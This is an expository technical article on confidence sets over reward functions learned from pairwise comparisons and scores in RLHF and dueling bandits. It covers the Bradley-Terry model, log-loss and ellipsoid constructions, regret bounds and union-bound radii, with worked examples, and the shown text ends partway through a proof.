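# Confidence sets over reward functions learned from preference feedback, and the policy guarantees they give

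## What does a confidence set over reward functions promise?

A confidence set over reward functions is the set of all candidate scoring rules that still fit the feedback a learning algorithm has received. The algorithm, or learner, has to choose actions that score well under a reward function it cannot observe, using only noisy judgements of the actions it tries. Fitting a single reward function to those judgements gives a guess with no measure of its error. Keeping every reward function that fits nearly as well as the best one shows how far off the guess could be, which gives a bound on how much worse the learner does than the best possible policy. This matters in practice because developers train language models on such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the comparisons, and training pushes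 the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly.

The theory combines work from different decades. Zermelo proposed the usual model of paired comparisons in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). In dueling bandit problems, a learner picks two options per round and sees only which of them won. These problems date from 2009, when Yue and Joachims posed one for search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* and Yue, Broder and colleagues studied another in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. In 2013, Russo and Van Roy showed how confidence sets give performance bounds for almost any class of bounded reward functions in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*.

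### The setting

When a language model answers prompts, the prompt is the context and the answer is the action. A policy is a rule that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over answers, so the language model is itself a policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses the example of a doctor, where the patient's history is the context and the treatment is the action. In both cases, the learner's actions have no influence on which prompts or patients arrive later.

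To keep the notation short, x stands for a prompt together with one answer to it, and x' for the same prompt with another answer. A reward function f gives a number to every such x. The true one, f*, is unknown. What the learner has is a reward class F, the set of candidates that it considers, which might be all weighted sums of a fixed list of features, or every function that a particular neural network can compute. Two assumptions tie F to the world. Realizability is the assumption that f* belongs to F. Boundedness is the assumption that every f in F takes values between -S and S, so that the rewards of two answers differ by at most 2S. (Conventions vary. Russo and Van Roy let rewards run from 0 to a constant C, which corresponds to 2S here, and Foster and Rakhlin use the range from 0 to 1.)

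Feedback comes in one of two forms. A rater may give a score, which equals f*(x) plus noise that averages to zero and rarely takes extreme values. Or a labeller sees x and x' and picks one, which produces a binary label y, equal to 1 if the labeller prefers x. The Bradley-Terry model connects the label to the rewards:

P(y = 1) = σ(f*(x) - f*(x')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. If the two answers have equal reward, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. With a reward difference of 1, the labeller prefers the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, about 88%. One way to derive this formula is to assume that the labeller perceives each answer's reward with an independent error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, then picks the answer that looks better.

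Ten answers to one prompt form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own preference probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, nine numbers determine all 45. The drawback, as Fang and colleagues point out, is that the model cannot represent cyclic preferences. If a labeller tends to prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies a preference for A over C at least as strong as either, so no Bradley-Terry reward fits a labeller who tends to prefer C to A instead.

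### Comparisons reveal only differences

Adding 5 to the reward of every answer changes no preference probability, because σ takes only the difference between two rewards as input. Comparisons therefore identify rewards up to a constant at best. Since both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, the added amount can even vary between prompts without affecting the preference probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy.

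This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of answers, but it means that the learner is learning the difference f(x) - f(x'), and everything later in the theory concerns differences. It also makes realizability slightly easier to satisfy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that a class can reproduce the true preference probabilities even when f* lies outside it, provided that some member differs from f* only by a shift for each prompt. Another way to handle the free constant is to measure everything against one fixed point. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) compare each new behaviour with a single stored one and learn how much better or worse it is.

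Identifying rewards up to a constant also requires the right comparisons. For a finite list of items whose rewards are free parameters, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of observed wins leads from any item to any other. If labellers compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, and nothing in the reward class links the two groups, the labels give no information about the difference in reward between a poem and a proof.

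A further requirement concerns the noise in the labels. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine if the learner does not know the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities, or if that function is flat, as it is for a labeller who always picks the better option. The learner can infer only the order of the rewards from such a labeller's choices. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, and the learner must choose between an action that leads to B for certain and one that leads to A or C with equal chance. The right choice depends on whether B's reward is above the midpoint of the other two, which the order does not determine. If the labeller errs more often on close calls, the learner can infer the sizes of the gaps between rewards from how often the errors occur.

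### Suboptimality and regret

The value of a policy is the average true reward of the answers it gives. Suboptimality is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner chose. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes both values equally, so it is enough to know the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. Regret is suboptimality summed over learning rounds 1 to T.

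*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) describes the two usual ways to measure regret when the learner shows two answers per round. Average regret compares the reward of the best possible answer with the mean reward of the two shown, and weak regret compares it with the reward of the better one. If the best possible answer has reward 1.0 and the learner shows answers with rewards 0.8 and 0.4, the average regret for that round is 0.4 and the weak regret is 0.2. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so an upper bound on average regret also applies to weak regret. The usual aim is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, because the regret per round then tends to zero.

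### The learner chooses its own data

A textbook confidence interval assumes independent draws and a sample size fixed in advance. Online RLHF violates both assumptions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, describes a system that takes prompts in batches of 64, generates two answers to each, and receives a choice between them. It then updates a reward model and the language model, and the updated language model writes the answers for the next batch. The answers compared in batch 100 therefore depend on every label in the previous 99 batches. In the offline alternative, the initial model writes all the answers, so no label influences a later comparison. Asghari and colleagues report that their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. This result shows why developers might accept the statistical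 difficulties of online RLHF, but it doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of adaptivity, because several innovations contributed to it and a simulator stood in for the human labellers.

A learner that uses earlier results to decide whether to keep collecting comparisons can get a biased estimate, even if each label is unbiased. Suppose two answers are equally good, so each wins a comparison with probability 1/2. The learner compares them once. If the first answer loses, the learner drops it; if it wins, the learner compares them a second time and then stops. The first answer's observed win rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. The average is 0.375, below the true rate of 1/2, because the learner stops after an initial loss but collects another label after an initial win.

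Such errors can last forever. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with numerical scores, in which one option always scores 1/2 and another scores 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average score. With probability 1/4, the second option scores 0 on its only trial and the learner never picks it again, losing 1/4 per round in expectation from then on.

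Much of the statistical theory of the Bradley-Terry model does not apply to such a learner because, as Fang and colleagues note, it usually assumes that the choice of which items to compare is independent of how good they are. Past data affect which pair is shown next, but given that pair and the entire history, the next label still follows the Bradley-Terry probability for the pair. The confidence sets rely on martingale inequalities, which apply to sequences with this property.

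### The guarantee

Write F_t for the confidence set at the start of round t: the members of F whose loss on the data so far is within a stated margin of the smallest loss that any member achieves. The promise is then one line:

P(f* is in F_t for every t) ≥ 1 - δ.

The event inside the brackets is coverage, and δ is the failure probability the designer allows, say 0.05. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove the statement for comparisons. Foster and Rakhlin prove it for scores over T rounds, and their result holds for any rule the learner uses to pick actions. Russo and Van Roy obtain 1 - 2δ, which gives the same guarantee after halving δ.

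The words "for every t" are inside the probability, so the guarantee covers all rounds at once, as a learner that acts on its set in every round needs. With δ = 0.05, if the whole run of T rounds were repeated many times with fresh labels, the true reward f* would stay in the set from the first round to the last in at least 95% of the repetitions. A separate guarantee for each round would be much weaker, because the 5% of failures could fall on different repetitions at different rounds until nearly every run had lost f* at some point.

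The probability is over the labels and any randomness the learner uses, while the true reward f* is fixed. After a run, the resulting set either contains f* or does not, and 1 - δ describes how reliably the procedure produces sets that contain it. Saying "given these labels, f* is in this set with probability 95%" would require a prior distribution over reward functions, which this theory does not use.

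Coverage alone is also easy to achieve. The whole class F covers the true reward function with certainty, so a learner that never discards a candidate always has coverage but learns nothing. Even a well-designed set may be tight in one region and loose in another. After a thousand comparisons between poems, the members of F_t may agree closely about poems but disagree about proofs as much as they did before any comparisons.

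The proof assumes realizability, and the confidence set does not show when that assumption is false. The best-fitting candidate always belongs to F_t by construction, so the set is never empty, however badly all the candidates fit. Realizability can fail even when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. In the experiment of Asghari and colleagues, the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, because a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro computes the choice probabilities and the software samples the choices from them. But the reward models trained on these choices start from a far smaller language model, with nine billion parameters, and there is no guarantee that any setting of their parameters reproduces the Gemini-based model's rewards.

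In the theorem, f* is whatever function generates the labels, which may differ from what people would want on reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses labellers who partly fall back on habits, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Such a habit can take the form of a score, in which case the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels perfectly and the fitted reward absorbs the habit. Suppose a labeller on reflection would rate the longer of two answers 0.3 higher, but a habitual taste for brevity counts 0.5 against it. The labels then follow a difference of -0.2, so the longer answer wins only about 45% of the time, and more data of the same sort will only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order. A confidence set can have perfect coverage of the reward that includes this habit. This seems to me the limitation most likely to matter in practice, because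 neither enlarging F nor adding labels removes it.

### From coverage to regret

The guarantee that coverage gives depends on how much the functions in the set still differ. For a pair of answers x and x', the width ω_t(x, x') is the largest gap between any two members of F_t in their values of f(x) - f(x'). Suppose the values of f(A) - f(B) range from -0.1 to 0.6 across the set, a width of 0.7. If coverage holds, the true difference is also in that range, so A is at most 0.1 worse than B, and B is at most 0.6 worse than A. Once further labels raise the lower end above zero, coverage guarantees that A is better.

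Russo and Van Roy turn this into a regret bound for an optimistic learner, one that receives scores and takes the action whose highest possible reward within the set is largest. Its regret is at most the sum, over all rounds, of the set's width at the action taken, plus 2S for each round in which f* lies outside the set. Ben Yahmed and colleagues make the second term negligible by setting δ to 1/T². Even if coverage fails in all T rounds, that term is at most 2ST, so it adds at most 2S/T to the expected regret.

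Coverage does not bound the widths. The data force the members of F_t to agree roughly with f* on the answers the learner has already tried, but the regret in round t depends on how much they disagree about the answer it is about to try. Foster and Rakhlin identify this mismatch as the reason a valid confidence set does not by itself imply low regret. The eluder dimension, a property of the class F, measures how long a learner can keep encountering answers whose rewards are still largely uncertain given its earlier data.

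## How is the set built from comparisons or scores?

A candidate stays in the confidence set if it predicts the labels nearly as well as the best candidate does, so building the set requires a measure of prediction error. Comparisons don't reveal rewards, so the learner cannot subtract a predicted reward from an observed one. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore use the log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a candidate gave to the observed label. A candidate that gives A an 88% chance of beating C has a log-loss of 0.13 if A wins and 2.13 if C wins.

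At the start of round t, the learner builds the set in four steps.

1. For each candidate f and each past comparison i of x_i with x_i', compute the predicted probability that x_i wins, p_i(f) = σ(f(x_i) - f(x_i')).
2. Add up the log-losses over all past comparisons: L_t(f) = Σ [-y_i log p_i(f) - (1 - y_i) log(1 - p_i(f))].
3. Find the candidate with the smallest total. This is the maximum-likelihood candidate, written f̂_t, because a small total log-loss means that the candidate gave the observed labels a high joint probability.
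4. Keep every candidate whose total is within the radius β_t of that minimum: F_t = {f in F : L_t(f) ≤ L_t(f̂_t) + β_t}.

The formula for L_t has no term for how the learner chose its pairs. Given the past labels, that choice has the same probability under every candidate, so this probability cancels when the learner compares the candidates' likelihoods.

Step 3 searches only within F because the log-loss may have no minimum without the bound S. If A has won all its comparisons so far, a higher reward for A always lowers the log-loss, so the unbounded estimate would grow to infinity. A common alternative is to penalise large parameters, but the estimate may then fall outside F. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, point out that the known ways of projecting it back without loosening the confidence set require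 non-convex optimisation, which is computationally intractable.

### An example with four candidates

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reward class has four members. The first, f1, is the true reward. The table lists the rewards and the preference probabilities that follow from them.

| Candidate | Rewards of A, B, C | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
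| f1 (true) | 1, 0, -1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| f2 | 0, 1, -1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| f3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f4 | 1, 0, 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

With δ = 0.05, a radius of log(4/0.05) = 4.38 is large enough for coverage because it splits the failure probability equally among the four candidates. If the learner compares A with B ten times and A wins seven, the total log-losses are 6.13 for f1 and f4, 6.93 for f3 and 10.13 for f2. The loss of f2 is 4.00 above the minimum, which is within the radius, so f2 stays in the set. If A also wins an eleventh comparison, the gap grows to 5.00 and f2 drops out.

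Each win for A raises the gap between f2 and f1 by 1, and each win for B lowers it by 1. A lead of five wins for A therefore excludes f2, while a lead of five for B would exclude the true reward. The probability that B ever gains such a lead is e^(-5), or about 0.7%.

To predict how many labels a wrong candidate survives, compute how much its log-loss exceeds that of f1 on an average label. If x wins with true probability p and the candidate predicts q, the average excess is

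D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 - p) log((1 - p)/(1 - q)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions. For f2 on the pair A and B, it is 0.731 × log(0.731/0.269) + 0.269 × log(0.269/0.731) = 0.462. Dividing 4.38 by 0.462 gives 9.5, so the expected excess crosses the radius after about 10 labels. The next table gives the excess per label for every wrong candidate and every pair, with the number of labels needed in brackets.

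| Candidate | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | 0.462 (9.5) | 0.067 (65.3) | 0.083 (53.0) |
| f3 | 0.111 (39.5) | 0.328 (13.4) | 0.111 (39.5) |
| f4 | 0 (never) | 0.829 (5.3) | 1.007 (4.4) |

On comparisons of A with B, f3 stays in the set about four times as long as f2, because predicting an even contest when the truth is 73 to 27 is a smaller error than predicting the reverse, as f2 does. These counts are averages. After 40 comparisons of A with B, the excess of f3 has a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.8, so f3 will leave the set much earlier in some runs and much later in others.

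Comparisons between A and B cannot remove f4, however many are collected. A's reward is 1 higher than B's under both f1 and f4, so the two candidates have the same log-loss on every such label. But C is the best answer under f4 and the worst under f1. Once the labels have removed f2 and f3, the width for the pair A and B is zero, since f1 and f4 give the same difference. For the pair A and C, the true difference is 2 and f4's is -1, so the width is still 3, as it was before the first label, when all four candidates were in the set.

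About five comparisons of A with C settle that question. Comparing only A with C would eventually exclude all the wrong candidates, but excluding f2 would take about 65 labels. Mixing the two pairs takes far fewer labels because a candidate's log-loss accumulates across them. With 19 labels, 8 comparing A with B and 11 comparing A with C, each wrong candidate's expected excess log-loss is above 4.38.

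### What membership implies

A large class has too many candidates to check one at a time, so the theory needs a result that holds for every member of the set at once. Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtain one in two steps. First, a member's total log-loss is at most β_t above the minimum. The total for the true reward, f*, cannot be below the minimum, so the member's total is also at most β_t above that of f*.

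That inequality concerns the labels that happened to occur, and a wrong candidate can have a low loss on them by luck. The second step limits the luck. With probability at least 1 - δ, for every candidate and every round, the expected excess on the compared pairs is at most twice the sum of the observed excess and β_t. Together, the two steps give

Σ D(p_i(f*), p_i(f)) ≤ 4β_t for every f in F_t,

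where the sum runs over the comparisons made so far. Coverage and this inequality hold together with probability at least 1 - 2δ, for the radius that Ben Yahmed and colleagues use. Pinsker's inequality says that D(p, q) is at least 2(p - q)², so it follows that

Σ (p_i(f) - p_i(f*))² ≤ 2β_t.

Every reward function still in the set therefore predicts preference probabilities close to the true ones, on average over the comparisons made. Converting these probability errors into reward errors requires dividing by the slope of the sigmoid, which introduces the constant κ.

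The bound applies to a sum, so it only weakly limits the error on any single comparison. The largest possible error in a probability is 1, so one comparison adds at most 1 to the sum. If 2β_t is 20, a candidate can be completely wrong about a pair that the learner has compared once. The sum has no term for a pair the learner has never compared, so any knowledge about that pair has to come from the structure of the class. If each answer's reward is a free parameter, accurate reward differences between A and B and between A and C determine the difference between B and C. In the example, labels on A and B gave no help with C because the class contained f4.

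### Why the set shrinks while its radius grows

The radius β_t never decreases, and in most constructions it grows with the number of labels. A larger radius alone would admit more candidates, but the set still tends to shrink because a wrong candidate's excess loss grows much faster than the radius, provided that the learner keeps comparing pairs on which that candidate is wrong.

Suppose a candidate's predicted probability is off by 0.1 on every compared pair. Each comparison adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, so the candidate stays in the set for at most 200β_t comparisons. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, Lee and colleagues prove coverage with a radius that grows in proportion to d log t. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 then adds about 2.3d to the radius, or about 7 with three features. Over the same 9,000 labels, f3's excess of 0.111 per label adds up to about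 1,000.

The sets need not be nested. A candidate just outside the set in one round can return in the next, either because the radius has grown or because the latest labels favoured it. The coverage guarantee is that the true reward lies in every set of the run simultaneously, so a learner can also keep only the candidates that have belonged to every set so far, without increasing the failure probability.

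### Scores and the ridge ellipsoid

When a rater gives a number instead of a choice, squared error can replace log-loss. The standard construction assumes linear rewards, f(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ, where φ(x) is a vector of d known features of the answer and θ is a vector of unknown weights. It also assumes that φ(x) has length at most 1 and the true θ has length at most S, so the true rewards lie between -S and S. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, write out the construction for a learner that can collect only a small number of scores.

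The estimate comes from ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ times the squared length of θ. For scores r_1 to r_n, the solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(x_i) r_i, with Λ = λI + Σ φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ.

Λ is the design matrix. It is a d-by-d table that records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space, and the term λI makes it invertible even when some directions have no data. The confidence set contains every θ with

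(θ - θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ - θ̂) ≤ α²,

α = √λ S + ν √(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + n/λ)),

where ν describes the size of the noise in a score (its standard deviation, if the noise is Gaussian). This region is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, narrow in the directions with many scores and wide in the others. Zhang and colleagues take the inequality behind it from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, and it holds simultaneously for all the sets of scores that the learner encounters.

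Like the set for comparisons, the ellipsoid contains every candidate whose loss is within a margin of the smallest. The loss here is the penalised squared error, and the left side of the condition is exactly the amount by which it exceeds its minimum. Because this loss is quadratic in θ, the set has a closed formula.

For any answer x, every reward function in the ellipsoid gives a reward within α √(φ(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x)) of the estimate. The width for a pair of answers x and x' is at most 2α √((φ(x) - φ(x'))ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (φ(x) - φ(x'))).

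In a simple example, the rewards of two answers, A and B, are separate free parameters, and the learner has 99 scores of A and none of B. If λ, S and ν are all 1 and δ is 0.05, then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α is 4.9. The set gives A's reward to within ±0.49. A textbook 95% interval for 99 independent scores would be about ±0.20, less than half as wide, because it doesn't have to hold for all rounds and both answers together. For B, the interval is ±4.9 around an estimate of zero. This is wider than the range of -1 to 1 already assumed for rewards, so the learner has learned nothing about B from the scores of A.

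### Combining comparisons and scores

A learner with both kinds of feedback can add the two losses:

L_t(f) = (log-loss on the comparisons) + Σ (r_i - f(x_i))² / (2ν²).

It then keeps the candidates whose totals are within β_t of the smallest, as before. The second term is the negative log-likelihood of the scores under Gaussian noise, up to a constant shared by all candidates. Under each candidate, the joint likelihood is the product of each observation's probability given the history, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

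Lee and colleagues prove coverage for one kind of feedback at a time, but the central step of their proof applies to a single observation. It uses the ratio of the probability that a candidate gives to the next observation to the probability that the true reward gives to it. Under the true reward, this ratio averages 1, whatever the past data. This holds for both binary labels and Gaussian scores, so the learner may mix them in any order. For a finite class of |F| candidates, the radius log(|F|/δ) still gives coverage. The argument also works for non-Gaussian noise if its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation ν, because the ratio then averages at most 1.

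In the four-candidate example, suppose a rater can score C with noise of standard deviation 2. The true reward of C is -1 and f4 assigns it 2, so each score adds 3²/(2 × 2²) = 1.125 to the expected excess of f4. Two scores add 2.25, and three comparisons of A with C add 2.49. Neither amount exceeds 4.38 alone, but their sum of 4.74 does.

The division by 2ν² determines how much weight scores get relative to comparisons. If the designer assumes a ν that is too small, scores get too much weight and the set may exclude the true reward. Both kinds of feedback must also refer to the same f*. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of reward, since a difference of 1 means a 73% preference, but a rater's points on a ten-point scale need not match that unit. Unless the designer knows the conversion, the reward class must include it as extra unknown parameters.

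### An ellipsoid for comparisons

With linear rewards, the log-loss set for comparisons is convex but has no closed formula. Computing its width for a pair requires solving an optimisation problem, and a learner may have to do this for every pair it considers. An ellipsoid like the one for scores would be much easier to use.

Write z_i for the difference in features between the two answers in comparison i, and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood weights. The matrix that takes the place of Λ is the Hessian of the log-loss at the estimate, meaning its matrix of second derivatives:

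H_t = Σ σ'(z_iᵀθ̂) z_i z_iᵀ.

It differs from the design matrix in that each comparison is weighted by σ', the slope of the sigmoid. This weight equals p(1 - p), where p is the win probability that the estimate predicts. It is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much, for a contest that the estimate puts at 98 to 2. The outcome of the second contest is nearly certain in advance, so observing it gives little information about the exact size of the gap.

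Other algorithms leave out the weight. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) starts from λI and adds z zᵀ for each comparison, where z is the difference between the average features of the two policies compared. In an unweighted matrix, a comparison whose outcome was nearly certain counts as much as one that could have gone either way. To remain valid, the analysis must then assume the smallest possible slope everywhere, so the radius depends on κ.

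For the weighted matrix, Ben Yahmed and colleagues state that the exact set lies inside the ellipsoid

(θ - θ̂)ᵀ H_t (θ - θ̂) ≤ 2(1 + 2S) β_t.

If the log-loss were exactly quadratic, its excess over the minimum would be half the left side, and the right side would be 2β_t. The remaining factor, 1 + 2S, accounts for the change in the log-loss's curvature between θ̂ and other members of the set. The ellipsoid contains the exact set, so it has coverage whenever the exact set does, but it can be wider by a factor of up to √(1 + 2S).

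An example with a single pair shows how much this can matter. Suppose A has won 9 of 12 comparisons with B, the radius is still 4.38, and S is 2. The next table shows which of all possible reward differences between A and B remain in each set, both for this case and for 90 wins out of 120.

| Set | 9 wins of 12 | 90 wins of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact log-loss set | -0.70 to 3.60 | 0.50 to 1.76 |
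| Ellipsoid with 2β_t | -0.88 to 3.07 | 0.47 to 1.72 |
| Ellipsoid with 2(1 + 2S)β_t | -3.31 to 5.51 | -0.30 to 2.49 |

After 12 labels, the ellipsoid without the extra factor omits differences between 3.07 and 3.60 that belong to the exact set, so it could exclude the true reward when the exact set contains it. After 120 labels, the two nearly coincide. Lee and colleagues explain that the quadratic approximation improves as labels accumulate because the radius becomes small relative to the number of labels, so the remaining candidates lie closer to the estimate. But the ellipsoid that comes with a proof is still more than twice as wide as the exact set and, unlike it, does not yet show that A is better than B.

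The replacement is therefore always safe with the extra factor, which enlarges the set only slightly when S is small. Without the factor, it is an approximation that works well when the learner has many informative comparisons in every relevant direction. In a direction without any comparisons, H_t is zero and the ellipsoid extends to infinity. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add λI to the matrix, which enlarges the bound by a term proportional to S²λ. Intersecting the ellipsoid with the original class has a similar effect.

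Lee and colleagues also compared the ellipsoid with the exact set in simulations with binary feedback on single options. Each option had two features, the learner saw 20 new options in each of 10,000 rounds, and S took values from 4 to 10. An optimistic learner had lower regret with the exact set than with the ellipsoid, using the constants from the theorems in both cases. The ellipsoid version still had lower regret than three earlier algorithms. One of these, OFULog+, finished with a much smaller confidence set than the ellipsoid but had much higher regret. Lee and colleagues suspect this is due to how the shape of the set interacts with the options available in each round, but they leave the question open.

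## How large must the set be, and what does the union bound cost?

The radius β_t must be large enough that noise in the labels excludes f* from the confidence set with probability at most δ. But a larger radius keeps more wrong candidates, so we want the smallest radius that we can prove is large enough. For a finite class F, β_t = log(|F|/δ) is large enough. The four-candidate example used this value with δ = 0.05, which gives log(4/0.05) = 4.38.

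### The proof for a finite class

The true reward leaves the set only when some other candidate fits the labels better than f* by more than β_t. To see how far luck can carry a wrong candidate, fix one candidate f in advance and follow the ratio

M_t(f) = exp(L_t(f*) - L_t(f)).

This is the probability that f gave to the labels so far, divided by the probability that f* gave to them. It equals 1 before the first label. Suppose f* gives A a 73% chance of beating B and f gives A a 27% chance. A win for A multiplies the ratio by 0.27/0.73, and a win for B multiplies it by 0.73/0.27. The average factor is

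0.73 × (0.27/0.73) + 0.27 × (0.73/0.27) = 0.27 + 0.73 = 1.

For every candidate f and every pair, the true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of f's probabilities for the two outcomes, which is 1.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the whole history, equals its current value. M_t(f) is a martingale even when the learner uses past labels to choose the next pair, because the next factor has mean 1 whichever pair is chosen.

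Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler who starts with one pound, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 pounds would have an expected fortune of more than one pound, but fair bets cannot raise the expected fortune above its starting value.

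The last step is the union bound. Apply Ville's inequality to each candidate with failure probability δ/|F|, so that the probabilities add up to at most δ. Then, with probability at least 1 - δ, every candidate f satisfies

L_t(f*) < L_t(f) + log(|F|/δ) in every round t.

This holds for every candidate, including the maximum-likelihood candidate f̂_t, so f* is in every F_t. The proof needs the union bound here because Ville's inequality applies to a candidate fixed before the data, and f̂_t depends on the labels.

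Ville's inequality is exact in the example. When B leads A by five wins, the ratio for f2 is e^5, so the inequality bounds the probability of such a lead by e^(-5), which is the true probability. The union bound is looser because it allocates a quarter of δ to the impossible event that f* fits much better than itself. A radius of log(3/0.05) = 4.09 would therefore also have been valid.

### Other places where a union bound enters

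A proof needs a union bound wherever several events must all hold at once. The next table shows how much each union bound enlarges the confidence set, with examples for δ = 0.05.

| Events that must all go well | Added to the radius | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates in a finite class | log of their number | 13.8 for a million candidates |
| All rounds, with a separate bound for each | log(t(t + 1)), about 2 log t | 13.8 at round 1,000 |
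| All rounds, with Ville's inequality | nothing | 0 |
| All members of a cover, for d weights | d log(1 + 2S/ε), plus the cover's error | 79.1 for d = 10, S = 5, ε = 0.01 and 1,000 labels |
| K confidence sets at once | log K | 4.6 for 100 sets |

A union bound over rounds divides δ among them, which enlarges the radius. A proof that bounds the ratio at one round at a time can give round t a share of δ/(t(t + 1)), because these shares add up to δ. At round 1,000, this would more than quadruple the radius of 4.38. Some proofs can't use the likelihood ratio as their martingale and fall between the two extremes. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bernstein-type inequality, which depends on the variance of the losses. The proof sorts the accumulated variance into ranges, each e times as large as the one before, and takes a union bound over ranges instead of rounds.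 The number of ranges grows only with log t, so the term for rounds is log(e + log(1 + t)), or 2.3 at round 1,000.

A learner that keeps one reward function for helpfulness and another for safety, for example, needs both confidence sets to hold at once. Each set gets half of δ, which adds log 2, or about 0.7, to each radius. The version of Bakhtiari and colleagues' method for tasks with H steps needs the guarantee at every step, and H appears inside the logarithm in the same way. A learner that must also estimate how its environment responds to actions has to split δ similarly.

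If the class is infinite, log |F| is infinite, so the union bound is usually taken over a cover instead. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every member of the class is within a distance ε of one of them, and the covering number is the length of the shortest such list. For linear rewards with d weights in a ball of radius S, (1 + 2S/ε)^d weight vectors are enough. The confidence set's radius must also allow for the distance between f̂_t and the nearest function on the list.

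To compute that allowance, take the simplest kind of binary feedback, in which a rater approves or rejects a single answer and approves with probability σ(f*(x)). Changing a candidate's reward for x by ε changes its log-loss on that label by at most ε. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, moving the weights by ε therefore changes the total log-loss on t labels by at most εt, and a valid radius is

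log(1/δ) + d log(1 + 2S/ε) + εt.

With d = 10, S = 5, δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000, the radius is 149 at a cover scale of 0.1, 82 at 0.01, and 96 at 0.001. It is smallest at 0.01 because a coarser cover has a larger approximation error and a finer one puts more elements in the union bound.

### Averaging over candidates instead of counting them

Labels that mislead the learner toward one candidate nearly always mislead it toward similar candidates too, but the union bound adds the failure probabilities as if these events never overlapped. If a class contained a thousand copies of each of the four candidates, the union bound would raise the radius from 4.38 to log(4,000/0.05) = 11.29, although the chance that the set excludes f* would stay the same. A cover removes near-copies, but the designer must fix its scale before the data arrive.

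Averaging avoids this problem. Choose a probability distribution π over the candidates before seeing any labels, called a prior, and average their ratios:

M̄_t = Σ π(f) M_t(f).

An average of martingales that start at 1 is another martingale that starts at 1, so a single use of Ville's inequality bounds M̄_t in all rounds, without a union bound. With probability at least 1 - δ, the true reward then belongs in every round to the set of candidates f that satisfy

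L_t(f) ≤ -log Σ π(g) exp(-L_t(g)) + log(1/δ),

where the sum runs over all candidates g. The prior here is only a device in the proof. Coverage holds for a fixed f*, whether or not π describes anyone's beliefs about it.

In the example where A wins seven of ten comparisons with B, equal prior weights of 1/4 give a threshold 3.48 above the smallest loss. The loss of f2 is 4.00 above the minimum, so this threshold excludes f2, but the union-bound radius of 4.38 would keep it. The threshold is lower because f1 and f4 make the same prediction about A and B, and both add to the average. With equal weights, the threshold is never more than log(|F|/δ) above the minimum, and comes close to that only when one candidate fits far better than all the others.

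### A radius for infinitely many linear rewards

With infinitely many candidates, a single one usually has prior probability zero, so the fit of f̂_t alone gives no information about the average. The proof needs a region of candidates that fit almost as well as f̂_t, and the confidence set's radius depends on that region's prior probability. Lee and colleagues give such a proof in four steps for linear rewards whose possible weights form a convex set Θ inside the ball of radius S.

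1. Take the uniform distribution Q over Θ as the prior. The average of M_t(θ) under Q is a martingale, so with probability at least 1 - δ its logarithm stays below log(1/δ) in every round.

2. Replace the logarithm of an average by something easier to compute. The Donsker-Varadhan formula implies that, for any function g and any distribution P over Θ,

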